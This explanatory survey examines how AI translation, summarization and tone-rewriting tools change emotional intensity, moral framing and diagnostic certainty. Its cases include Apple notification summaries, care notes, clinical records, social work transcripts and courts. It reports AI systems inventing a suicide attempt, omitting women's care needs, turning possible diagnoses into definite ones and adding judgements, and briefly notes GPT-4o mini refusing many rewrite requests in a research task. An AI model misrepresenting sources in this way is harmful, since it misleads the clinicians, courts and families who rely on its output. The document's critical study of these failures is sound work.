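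Companies that build DeepL into their own software can also write up to ten instructions per request, such as "Use a friendly, diplomatic tone". DeepL's *Learn how to create effective custom instructions to customize your translation behavior* advises saying what the translation should do instead of what it shouldn't, so "Keep insults as strong as in the original" would be a better instruction than "Don't soften the insults". The system applies instructions passage by passage, which suits word choice but not the gradual build-up of anger over a long letter.

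OpenAI launched ChatGPT Translate in January 2026. Its presets make a translation more fluent or business formal, or adapt it for academics or a child, according to Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* (2026). Users can also type their own requests. Google Translate took a different approach in February, showing alternative translations with advice on when to use each and letting users ask about their own situation (Sheets, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, 2026). This helps people who can't judge the target language.

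None of these menus has a setting for emotional intensity. A user who wants a translated complaint to stay exactly as angry as the original has to type that request, and a similar request had little measurable effect in Wiśniewski and Czudy's tests. A court interpreter, by contrast, has a duty to keep the speaker's register without being asked.

Speech translation preserves some feeling through the voice. DeepL's September 2026 update keeps the speaker's voice and manner of speaking, according to CoRRiENTE's *DeepL Voice、話者の声質や感情を保った音声翻訳に対応。遅延2秒を目指す次世代モデルも開発* (2026). The Decoder reports that Google's live translation aims to keep tone, intonation and rhythm. A listener may then hear anger even if the translated words are mild. But a furious voice speaking polite Japanese could sound sarcastic, and copying the voice does not help the system choose between the blunt *naose* and the polite *naoshite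 kudasai*.

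## Summaries of news and private messages: what happens to moral judgement

Unlike a translator, a summarizer has to leave out most sentences, and strong language is easy to cut. When protesters condemn a policy in a quotation several lines long, a summary can replace it with the verb "criticized." The shorter version is accurate and would pass a factual consistency check, but readers don't learn how strongly the protesters objected.

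*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) discusses a 2002 Kyodo News article about an American climate plan, in which the journalist quoted environmental groups as saying "We cannot accept it by any means". A summary could correctly report that the groups criticized the plan without conveying how strongly they condemned it, which the journalist had chosen to show. In the articles the researchers tested, quotations made up 9% of the text but contained 16% of the morally charged words, so a summarizer that cuts quotations removes a disproportionate share of the moral judgement.

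### Asking a model to keep the moral words

The researchers used 400 news articles in which people had marked every event (any action or occurrence) and labelled it morally charged or neutral. About 21% of the 45,000 events were morally charged. Three open models (Llama-3-70B, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek R1) summarized 60 of the articles in at most 200 words each.

The researchers compared five requests. In the first, they asked only for a summary, and in the second, they also asked the model to preserve the author's moral framing. In the other three, they added a list of moral words and told the model to keep as many as possible. One list came from the model itself, one from a classifier trained on the other 340 articles, and one from the human labels, which would not exist for a new article. The table shows the results for Llama.

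| Request | Moral words kept | Crowd rating (1–5) | Expert rating (1–5) | Quotations per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 1.2 |
| Preserve the framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 1.3 |
| Model lists the words first | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 4.0 |
| List from a classifier | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 3.4 |
| List from human labels | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 3.3 |

Each article contained about 19 different moral words. A plain summary kept 31% of them, and a summary made with the human labels kept 53%. The other two models kept different numbers of moral words, but the five requests ranked in the same order for all three models.

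The 31% doesn't show that models drop moral words at a higher rate than other words. The articles average about 25 sentences, so Llama's plain summaries, at 153 words, are probably between a quarter and a third of the original length. Liscio and colleagues don't report how many neutral words the summaries kept, which would be the natural comparison.

Llama was poor at finding the moral words itself, with an F1 score of 22 out of 100 against the human labels, compared with 47 for the classifier. Giving it a list of moral words had little effect on the factual accuracy of its summaries. On a test of whether a summary answers questions about the article, Llama scored between 3.70 and 3.77 with a list and 3.76 without one. It scored 3.45 when the request mentioned moral framing but gave no list.

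### Why keeping the words doesn't keep the framing

For the crowd ratings, 62 people in the United States judged Llama's summaries, two for each article. Each person highlighted the passages of the article that seemed morally framed, 6.6 on average, and then rated how well each summary preserved each passage. With the human labels, the summaries kept 71% more moral words, but their rating rose only from 3.15 to 3.33. With the classifier's list, they kept fewer moral words than with the human labels and were rated 3.40, although the difference between 3.33 and 3.40 could easily be chance. Across articles, the number of moral words in a summary did not correlate significantly with its rating.

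One reason is that readers highlighted different things from those labelled. A summary made with the human labels kept about four more moral words than a plain summary, but the number of highlighted passages that kept at least one moral word rose only from 2.0 to 2.7. The other extra words came from passages that had already kept one or from parts of the article that readers hadn't highlighted. The labels also cover only events, so a judgement in an adjective such as "cruel" may not count as a moral word.

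A summary can also keep an article's moral words but change its judgement. Suppose an article reports that residents condemned the council for betraying the families it had promised to rehouse. The summary "The council condemned residents who accused it of betraying families" keeps "condemned" and "betraying" but makes the council the one condemning. "Residents said the council had broken its promise to the families and should be ashamed" preserves the residents' judgement without using either word.

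A long list of words can also crowd out the article's main points. The human labels typically gave the model about 21 words to include, compared with 16 from the classifier. Summaries made with the human labels got the lowest ratings of the five when a reader had highlighted three or fewer passages, and the highest when the reader had highlighted four to six.

Eight researchers in media and communication then rated the summaries of 24 articles. They saw all five summaries of an article together and gave each a single rating, which probably explains why they found larger differences than the crowd did. The plain summaries scored clearly worse than the rest, but the sample was too small to distinguish between the other four.

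The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. Liscio and colleagues sorted the experts' reasons for preferring one summary to another. Lost moral framing accounted for 58% of the reasons relating to plain summaries, but only 2% of those relating to summaries made with the classifier. For summaries made with the human labels, the figure was 42%, even though these summaries kept the most moral words. One expert objected that a summary included only the view that a judge was wrong. Another noted that a summary presented the article's speculation as fact.

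Some summaries had the opposite fault and added judgement that the article lacked. Comments about this made up 23% of the total when the model listed the words itself, 17% with the human labels and 14% when the request just mentioned moral framing, but less than 3% with the plain request or the classifier's list. One summary called a revelation "a blow for the Trump campaign", though the article had not. Claude similarly added feelings that the writer had not expressed when van Nuenen asked it to preserve the writer's voice. A general request to keep the moral framing may lead a model to write in a moralizing style.

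Experts also praised summaries for keeping quotations. With the lists, Llama's summaries had three or four quotations each instead of one, close to the average of 4.3 in the articles. But some of these quotations were flawed. When Llama listed its own words for the climate article, it wrote that the groups had called the American plan a "regrettable" and "negative" stand, splitting one statement into two single-word quotations. Quoting a complete phrase and naming the speaker keeps the force of a judgement and shows whose it is.

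Liscio and colleagues warn that preserving a journalist's framing can also preserve stereotypes, and they suggest showing readers a neutral summary next to a faithful one.

### Training that favors neutral summaries

Length limits explain why a summary loses some strong words, but training may add to the loss. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) took two small models that had learned to summarize from examples and trained them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of output people prefer. This reduced the variance of sentiment scores in summaries of Reddit posts and news articles by 30% to 40%. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the further-trained models more neutral, rating their expressiveness 2.1 on average, compared with 3.4 before the extra training.

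The paper's explanation is less convincing than its main result. This kind of training maximizes

reward − β · (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its starting point. The researchers blame this penalty for the neutral tone. But the starting model was the more emotional one, so a stronger penalty should have kept the summaries emotional. They report the reverse: the variance was 0.210 at the start, 0.184 after training with β at 0.05, and 0.073 with β at 0.2. They also write that the penalty caused 82% of the suppression of emotional words. Their table instead shows that 82% of the penalty's own effect on those words was negative, while the corresponding figure for the reward was 58%.

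A different training method without an explicit penalty also made summaries 25% to 30% more neutral, which suggests that the preferences are at least partly responsible. If the people who choose between summaries disagree about strong wording, a neutral summary is the safe choice.

### Phone notifications

A phone notification summary has to fit in a line or two, while a news summary can run to about 200 words. In late 2024 Apple began to summarize notifications on its newest iPhones as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. On his birthday that October, Nick Spreen, a software developer in New York who was testing an early version, received several texts from his girlfriend ending their relationship. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Man Learns He's Being Dumped Via 'Dystopian' AI Summary of Texts*, his phone condensed them to "No longer in a relationship;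 wants belongings from the apartment."

Apple's instructions to the summarizer account for much of that style. An Ars Technica review, reposted in Kowatek's *Apple Intelligence notification summaries are honestly pretty bad*, reproduces them. Apple asks for clauses instead of full sentences and sets a limit of ten words. The break-up summary is ten words long and has no "I" or "you". It keeps the practical facts but doesn't show whether the sender was sad, angry or relieved.

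According to Entrepreneur, Spreen told Ars Technica that the real texts were more personal and that the summary "added a level of distance to it that wasn't a ...". The Latin Times quotes him comparing it to "a personal assistant who stays professional". The recipient of such a summary can also open the original messages, while a busy reader of summarized care notes may not check the originals.

Another summary made a message far more alarming. In October 2024, TechSpot reports, a user posted a text from his mother, "That hike almost killed me!", with Apple's summary of it. The summary included the words "attempted suicide", according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. TechSpot also cites a CNET example in which someone wrote that a personal trainer had "killed" them and the summary began "Trainer allegedly killed". In both cases the summarizer took an exaggeration literally,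 as Ministral seems to have done with the climate denier's sarcasm. Apple had instructed it not to summarize messages about violence or self-harm, but the hike message was about neither, and the summarizer added the suicide attempt itself.

The evidence for the hike summary is one user's screenshot, while Ars Technica interviewed Spreen. Neither case shows how often such errors happen. The nearest measurement, in AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), covers other kinds of invention. The study gave Apple's summarizing model 900 short, ambiguous descriptions of people, and in 15% of cases the summary added an association that the text didn't make. A Google model a third of its size did so in 6%. Such guesses are risky in summaries of private messages, because friends and relatives leave a lot unsaid.

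Apple changed its notification summaries because of errors in news, not private messages. In December 2024 some BBC readers received a summary that falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. In January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put other summaries in italics, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* adds that users could turn summaries off from the lock screen, and that Apple warned of possible mistakes.

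News summaries came back with iOS 26 in 2025. The test version warned that summarizing "may change the meaning of the original headlines", but AppleInsider found this warning only beside the news category, not the one for messages. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) announced a new generation of Apple Intelligence, so the 2024 errors come from an early version. Recipients can tell from italics and a warning that a machine wrote the line, but not whether the original was a joke.

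### Summaries of many people's comments

A summary of hundreds of reviews or comments also depends on how much weight the unhappy ones get. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels, scoring both with VADER, the word-list program. The reviews averaged 0.71 and the summaries 0.94. The gap was about 0.2 for good hotels and up to 0.45 for poor ones, and it was also larger for hotels with few reviews. The summaries therefore shifted scores upward and compressed the differences between hotels.

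Some of the gap probably comes from VADER. It adds up word values, so a text with more praise scores higher even if no single remark is warmer. A review that contains "good" twice scores 0.70 and a summary that contains it five times scores 0.93, which is almost exactly the difference Quan and Shen found. If summaries mention the room, the staff, the breakfast, the pool and the location, while a typical guest mentions two of them, the summaries will score higher without exaggerating anything.

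The gap is also larger for poor hotels partly because the scale stops at 1. If a hotel's reviews average 0.8, its summary can score at most 0.2 higher, while the summary of a hotel at 0.4 can score up to 0.6 higher. A better test would ask people to guess each hotel's star rating from its summary and compare the guesses with the real ratings. If the guesses bunched together, travelers would be losing information that the reviews contained.

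Summaries of single reviews don't show the same rise. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. They used GPT-4o mini to label each text and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Overall, the summary's label differed from the original's in about 22% of cases. The table shows the changes for GPT-3.5, as a percentage of all summaries.

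| Change | Amazon reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Negative to neutral | 3.9 | 11.2 |
| Neutral to positive | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Negative to positive | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Positive to negative | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The review summaries mostly moved toward neutral. Of the interview summaries, 13.1% moved toward neutral and 11.5% away from it. As a group they were therefore not much more neutral than the interviews, though many misrepresented the interview they summarized. Some of these changes may be labelling errors on borderline texts.

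The researchers also found that 5% to 8% of the review summaries drew more heavily on the beginning of the review. This could change the sentiment when a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, or when a complaint starts politely.

In a later version of the study, the overall share of changed labels is 26.5%, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The study also tested whether the changes affect decisions. Seventy people read either original product reviews or summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes the summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, so they were about 62% more likely.

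The researchers chose reviews that had changed the most when summarized, for example from negative to positive. In the earlier version, such reversals occurred in only 1% to 2% of review summaries. The purchase experiment therefore shows how much harm a bad summary can do, but gives little evidence about the average one. The team also tried 18 ways to prevent the errors, and none worked across all models and tasks.

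Strong objections may be important in a public consultation even when few people raise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions on a policy question and scored how well the summaries represented individual participants. Every model's summaries scored lower for participants who described their own view as a minority one. The researchers think this was partly because minority opinions were scarce in the discussion of tariffs and so easy to overlook.

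These scores measure whether an opinion appears in a summary, but not how strongly the summary expresses it. "Some residents raised concerns about the road" mentions the objectors, but it could describe mild doubts or a family's fear that a child will be killed there. Including the number of objectors and quoting a few of their sentences adds only a few lines and lets an official tell these cases apart.

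## Records and testimony: care notes, clinical reports and evidence

English councils decide how much care an older person gets partly from written accounts of what that person can and can't do. If a model summarizes such an account too mildly, the person may wait longer for help, and a manager who reads only the summary won't know the original was more urgent.

### The same care notes about a man and a woman

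Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether models summarize the same needs differently depending on the person's sex. The study used notes from a London council's records for 2010 to 2020, in which social workers briefly described older people's needs. Rickman had Llama 3 write a second version of each note with the person's sex swapped. For example, a Mrs Smith of 87 who couldn't move around her flat alone became a Mr Smith of 87 with the same difficulty. A program then discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs.

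Four models summarized both versions of all 617 notes at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. BART and T5 date from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B from 2024. The two versions of each note differ only in the person's sex, so a consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries must come from the model.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, but Gemma described men's needs in more severe terms than women's. The table shows how often some words appeared in Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each sex.

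| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

In one pair, the man with dementia was "unable to meet his needs at home", while the woman "requires assistance with daily living activities". Men were more often described as having a "complex medical history" where women had a "medical history", and women were more often described as coping "despite" their impairments. One man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's version replaced these with "health complications".

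The last row of the table suggests a second kind of softening. Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes" and then listed topics, such as her mobility and personal care, without reporting the note's details about them. The men's summaries more often began with the person's condition. In a summary of only 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), an opening like "The text describes" also takes up space that could hold a diagnosis.

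The average differences are smaller than these examples suggest. For men, Gemma used 4.7% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms. "Complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the men's summaries and 2.8% of the women's. Individual pairs are weak evidence because Rickman ran the models with their usual randomness, so Gemma would write two different summaries of the same note about the same woman. Summarizing each note twice would show how much of the difference within a pair is due to that randomness. But the total counts differ by too much to be chance, and summaries of about 400 invented notes showed a similar pattern.

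Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms to check whether Gemma had made up illnesses for the men. Only 18 invented diagnoses turned up in all 29,616 summaries, so the gap comes mainly from leaving out women's problems. Most of the women's summaries would therefore pass a factual consistency check.

The older models sometimes described women more critically instead. BART ended one woman's summary by saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which the man's summary didn't include. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. The difference isn't statistically significant, but as Rickman points out, a single such remark could affect how a professional treats that woman.

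Rickman didn't observe any care decisions, and a social worker who meets the person may correct a mild summary. The study also excluded notes that mention domestic violence, because swapping the sex would change the situation, so it can't show how models handle the cases where a mild summary might be most dangerous. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers. Llama 3's result shows the fault is avoidable. Rickman has published the code and the invented notes, so a council could run the same test on its own tool without exposing anyone's records.

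### Uncertain diagnoses that become definite

Medical notes also record how sure a doctor is. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" calls for treatment. In *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), three researchers measured how often models keep this difference. They used 1,200 American hospital documents, including discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program found 9,184 places where a writer had marked how certain a condition was, and sorted them into five levels:

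- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probable ("likely", "suspicious for")
- possible ("may represent", "cannot exclude")
- unclear ("indeterminate")
- still to be checked ("rule out")

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each summarized the document for the next clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. For each task, the researchers tried a plain request and one that also told the model to rely only on the source and keep uncertain statements uncertain. Among the conditions that the model still mentioned, the table shows the percentage that kept their level of certainty and the percentage that lost the marker of uncertainty altogether and so read as definite.

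| Model and task | Same level: plain request | Same level: keep uncertainty | Definite: plain request | Definite: keep uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, summary | 43 | 63 | 42 | 25 |
| Gemini, summary | 46 | 63 | 38 | 24 |
| gpt-oss, summary | 44 | 56 | 38 | 29 |
| Claude, patient version | 34 | 43 | 45 | 40 |
| Gemini, patient version | 39 | 46 | 43 | 37 |
| gpt-oss, patient version | 38 | 48 | 43 | 34 |

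The models added doubt to only 1% to 2% of the conditions, so nearly all the changes were toward certainty. The patient versions were worse than the summaries, although patients are less able to notice that the word "possible" has been removed.

The models also left out many conditions. Claude's plain summaries included 55.3% of them and kept the level of certainty for 43.3% of those, so about 24% of the original statements appeared with their certainty unchanged. When instructed to keep uncertainty, Claude included 67.8% and kept the level of certainty for 62.5% of those, or about 42% overall. A summary has to leave things out, so omission is less serious than false certainty, but a doctor who relies on the summary won't know which possibilities a colleague was still considering.

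The percentages for false certainty are probably too high, because the researchers have no level for a confirmed diagnosis and keep only one statement per condition in each document. If a hospital note records "concern for pneumonia" on Monday and a scan that confirms it on Wednesday, a summary that reports pneumonia is correct, but the program may count it as a lost uncertainty. In the patient versions, the program will also treat "we don't know yet whether you have pneumonia" as a definite statement if it recognizes only the clinical expressions on its list.

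The automatic labelling isn't very accurate either. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the program's extractions and judged 82% correct. The categories in the results don't account for 7% to 16% of the mentioned conditions.

These flaws affect both requests equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages. The instruction raised the share of conditions at the right level by 7 to 19 percentage points, with larger gains in summaries. This is a better result than Wiśniewski and Czudy got by asking models to preserve emotion in translation. One likely reason is that "keep uncertain statements uncertain" specifies what to look for in the text more clearly than "preserve the emotions" does.

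When asked directly, Gemini identified the right level of uncertainty for 78% of statements, though it sometimes confused "possible" with "probable". But its plain summaries preserved the original level of uncertainty for only 46% of conditions. Du and colleagues conclude that the model can distinguish these levels but favors short, fluent text. They suggest that it learned this from training texts whose writers had removed such qualifications for simplicity.

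BERTScore, the embedding-based score, was about 82% under all the conditions, so it didn't register the improvement.

A summary can make one statement more certain and another milder. If a note reads "Possible early dementia; unable to cook safely", a model might write "She has early dementia and needs some support with meals". This states as fact a diagnosis the doctor only thought possible, and it no longer mentions that cooking is unsafe for her.

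### Conversations that become social work records

Social workers increasingly record their conversations and have an AI tool write the official note. The tool transcribes the speech and then selects what goes in the record, so a wrong or missing statement can come from either step. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, studied these tools through 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. Its researcher Oliver Bruff described the results in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a February 2026 webinar.

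One social worker's AI-written record referred to suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before it entered the council's system. Other records omitted distress. One, for example, covered the weather or someone's pets when it should have reported that a child was distressed by the parents' intense arguments. Another social worker called the way a tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

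These are anecdotes, and no one knows how common such errors are. Bruff said that councils mostly evaluate the tools by the time they save. Many users do save time. Some interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, and several felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. Handwritten notes also omit things, and the interviews don't show whether AI-written records leave out more of a person's distress than the notes a tired social worker writes at the end of the day.

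Councils rely on social workers to catch mistakes, but there is little agreement about how. Some interviewees checked every line, which used up all the time they had saved. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors. Nobody reported errors in their own finished records, but some had seen them in colleagues' work. Social workers who read quickly are more likely to catch additions than omissions. They can spot an invented suicide risk by reading the record, but to notice that a child's distress is missing, they have to remember the conversation or listen to the recording.

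In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a British legal charity, warns that some tools delete the audio recording within 30 days as standard. Suppose a council asks a family court to take a child into care, partly because a record mentions the mother's suicidal thoughts, and she denies having mentioned any. Without the audio, the court can't settle the question. Lefley adds that the missing audio can also help dishonest people, who can dispute an accurate record knowing that nothing can contradict them.

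Family courts already receive such documents. In a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), the speaker noted that court documents frequently contain AI-generated text, partly because social workers use transcription tools. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that England's patient watchdog found both kinds of error, and that none of the 27 tools in use is regulated as a medical device. The government still wants more services to adopt AI, and in November 2026 it published guidance for social care, announced in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

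### What a court interpreter has to keep

Courts have long depended on interpreters and have detailed rules for them. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) requires interpreters to preserve the meaning, tone, style and register of what a person says, without adding or leaving out anything. They must interpret every statement, including apparent mistakes and anything obscene, rambling or incoherent. If a defendant shouts obscenities at a witness, the interpreter has to repeat them in English, even though this may hurt the defense. Under the same principle, a hesitant answer should stay hesitant.

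Other American courts have similar rules. The wording about obscene and rambling speech also appears in the older *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, written for states to adapt. Federal interpreters must preserve the "level of language used", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

Most of the rewriting described so far would break these rules. A model that turns "some drunk moron" into an "incident" changes the register and leaves out an insult, and one that refuses to translate an abusive comment leaves out the whole comment. Removing "perhaps" from testimony, as from a student's essay, would also break them, because a witness who isn't sure must not sound sure.

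The Nevada code allows some softening. Interpreters should convey the speaker's emotional emphasis, but "it may be in a slightly diminished form". If a witness weeps, the interpreter shouldn't, since this might look like mockery. The exception is reasonable because, according to the code, the judge and jury can see the witness's emotions for themselves. Readers of a translated letter or text message can't see the writer, so the same exception would remove feeling that they can't recover. In sign language, facial expressions are part of the language, so the code requires interpreters to use them.

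According to a U.S. Courts glossary, conference interpreters, unlike court interpreters, adopt the speaker's tone and convictions and often adjust the speech. Chatbots also tend to adjust the speech, but they often lose the tone. That may be acceptable at a conference or on holiday, but it is poorly suited to evidence.

Human interpreters don't always meet the standard either. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson recorded proceedings in American courts for *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990) and found that interpreters often changed the style of testimony, for example by making casual answers more formal or by adding polite forms and hedges. She also had more than 500 people, acting as jurors, listen to a Spanish-speaking witness testifying through an interpreter. In one version the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms of address, such as "sir", and in the other the interpreter left them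 out. Listeners found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy in the polite version.

The witness's Spanish was equally polite in both versions, so the interpreter alone caused the difference. The experiment measured impressions of a short recording, not verdicts, and a real jury would also see the witness and hear other evidence. Still, the effect came from a few words that don't change the facts. An interpreter who added such words for a rude witness would presumably help that witness at the other side's expense.

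Language models may have a similar effect. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers found writers who had used AI help friendlier and less angry. If friendliness affects jurors as politeness did, a model that polishes a witness statement may make the witness more believable. A model that turns a threatening message into a firm but civil one would help the sender and harm the recipient.

Berk-Seligson's work provides a human baseline, but it doesn't show whether models soften testimony more than interpreters do. To find out, researchers could give the same recorded testimony to qualified interpreters and to several models, and have bilingual raters compare the results. The raters should score the strongest passages, such as insults and expressions of fear, separately, because an average over long and mostly unemotional testimony would hide changes in them.

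Britain's Justice AI Unit is testing a tool that transcribes hearings and turns them into structured case notes. One trial is in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where a case can depend on whether a judge believes the person's account. The unit reports that judges take fewer notes, prepare documents faster and have more time to engage with the people in front of them. These results don't measure whether the notes show when a witness hesitated, contradicted herself or broke down.

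### An arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a translation error. According to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, he had posted a photo of himself on Facebook next to a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police questioned him for several hours before they realized the mistake and released him. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

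The photo probably made the false translation more believable, since attackers had used bulldozers before. Anyone who could read Arabic would have seen the mistake at once. The same year, Facebook's translator also made the opposite error in Myanmar, removing the threat from a call to kill.

Even accurate machine translation can produce mostly false alarms, because real threats are rare. Suppose police use a machine to translate 100,000 posts, of which 10 contain real threats, and the machine turns one harmless post in a thousand into a threat. The police would see about 100 false threats and at most 10 real ones, so more than 90% of the apparent threats would be errors. A translated threat is a good reason to have someone read the original, but it isn't enough to justify an arrest.

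### Keeping, quoting, marking and checking

The simplest protection is to keep the original, whether it is a recording, a letter or a post in another language. Saving the tool's name and the instructions it received also helps, but can't replace the original, because running a model again may produce a different text. According to Lefley, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service emphasize keeping the audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases. Social services have reasons to delete recordings, which may contain intimate details about a family and cost money to store. Hilborne reports that JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and the people affected to work out the rules together. One possible compromise is to keep the audio, with restricted access, for as long as somebody can challenge the record in court.

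Records should quote important statements word for word. Suppose a mother tells a social worker, "Some mornings I can't see the point of getting up." A summary might turn this into "reported low mood", which may be too mild, or "expressed suicidal ideation", which may be too strong, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell. If the record includes her exact sentence, a doctor or judge can form a view, and another professional can ask her what she meant. Records should also quote threats, insults and the wording of a diagnosis, such as a doctor's "cannot exclude". For a foreign-language message, the record should include the original beside the translation.

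Readers also need to know which parts a model wrote. In the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said his managers check that records are personal to each family and don't look as if AI had developed them. That is a sensible test of quality, but it makes the tool's contribution harder to see. Bruff wants decision makers to be able to identify the use of AI more easily. A note at the top of each record would satisfy both Morgan and Bruff. Labelling individual passages would be better, because a general warning doesn't show a judge which sentence to question. Even then, as Chen and Chen found, a label does little to restore what the rewrite removed.

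Someone qualified has to compare the new text with the original. For a translation, this means a person who knows both languages well, including their insults and levels of politeness. For a medical summary, it means a clinician. Checking also affects how the public sees these tools. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about a needs assessment where the social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings of fairness fell sharply when no check was mentioned. When the social worker checked the summary, participants rated the process as more transparent than handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for treating people as individuals.

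Ideally, someone should check a translation for changes in emotional intensity before it reaches a courtroom. Under the model jury instructions for federal courts in the western United States, jurors who know the language of a recording must still accept the English transcript, so that everyone considers the same evidence. This is fair to the other jurors, but it means that those most able to notice a softened threat must ignore what they hear.

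Checking every line can take as long as writing the note by hand, so it makes sense to start with the passages where a change of strength would do the most harm. These include statements about suicide, violence or abuse, what a person can't do without help, and how certain a diagnosis is. Software can help find them. Gemini recognized most expressions of uncertainty when asked, so a second program could list every "possible" and "unable" in the original and flag any missing from the summary. It will miss some cases, so it should point the reader to particular passages and leave the decision to the reader.

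## Changing the tone on request, and passing on a user's message

People often ask a language model to change the tone of their writing. Researchers call this task style transfer, which means changing a text's style, such as by making it more formal or less insulting, while keeping its content. They judge the result on both style and content, because either is easy to achieve alone. For example, copying the text unchanged keeps all the content, and replacing every complaint with "Thank you for your help" removes all the rudeness.

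### Removing hatred while keeping the content

*LLM in the Loop* collected 11,905 posts that people had labelled as hate speech and asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite each one without the hatred. The model refused 4,103 of them. A more detailed request produced rewrites for 474 of these, so the final collection, ParaDeHate, has 8,276 pairs. The table compares several methods on three scores from 0 to 1: the share of texts that a classifier labels non-toxic, the embedding similarity to the original, and the share that another classifier labels fluent.

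| Method | Non-toxic | Content kept | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the post unchanged | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Delete the toxic words | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Swap toxic words for neutral ones | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Small model trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Almost a third of the hateful posts pass the classifier unchanged (first row), probably because people can express hatred in polite words. Deleting every toxic word barely lowers the content score (second row), so insults count for very little as content by this measure.

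That is a questionable assumption for hate speech. If someone writes that a whole nationality should be thrown out of the country, the message itself is hostile. "I have some concerns about immigration policy" is fluent and non-toxic, but it expresses a different opinion. A content score of 0.74 doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini removed a slur or replaced the opinion.

The researchers also trained one model on people's rewrites of toxic texts and another on GPT-4o mini's rewrites. The model trained on people's rewrites scored higher for content (0.85 versus 0.70) but wrote less fluently. So people probably stayed closer to the original wording than GPT-4o mini did.

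### Turning the intensity down

Xie and Agrawal wanted to lower the intensity of a text one step at a time. They grouped 28 emotions by how strongly positive or negative the texts expressing them usually are, and linked related emotions. They then trained models on pairs of paraphrases, ordering each pair so that the second sentence was milder than the first. The trained models produced the exact target emotion about twice as often as models without this training.

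*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) describes a system for readers who want calmer news. One program measures how stimulating a text is, a second rewrites it, a third reviews what the person has read that week, and a fourth recommends a version to suit them. The rewriting program, which uses GPT-4.1 mini, has two modes. "Balanced" replaces sensational words with neutral ones, and "cool" also adds a sentence of background.

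The stimulus score is the sum of the probabilities that a classifier gives to anger, fear and surprise. Across 800 news texts, it averaged 0.482 for the originals, 0.419 in balanced mode and 0.389 in cool mode, reductions of 13% and 19%. Scores for sports and business news fell by at least a fifth, but scores for world news barely moved, which is reassuring because a report of a bombing has to mention the explosion.

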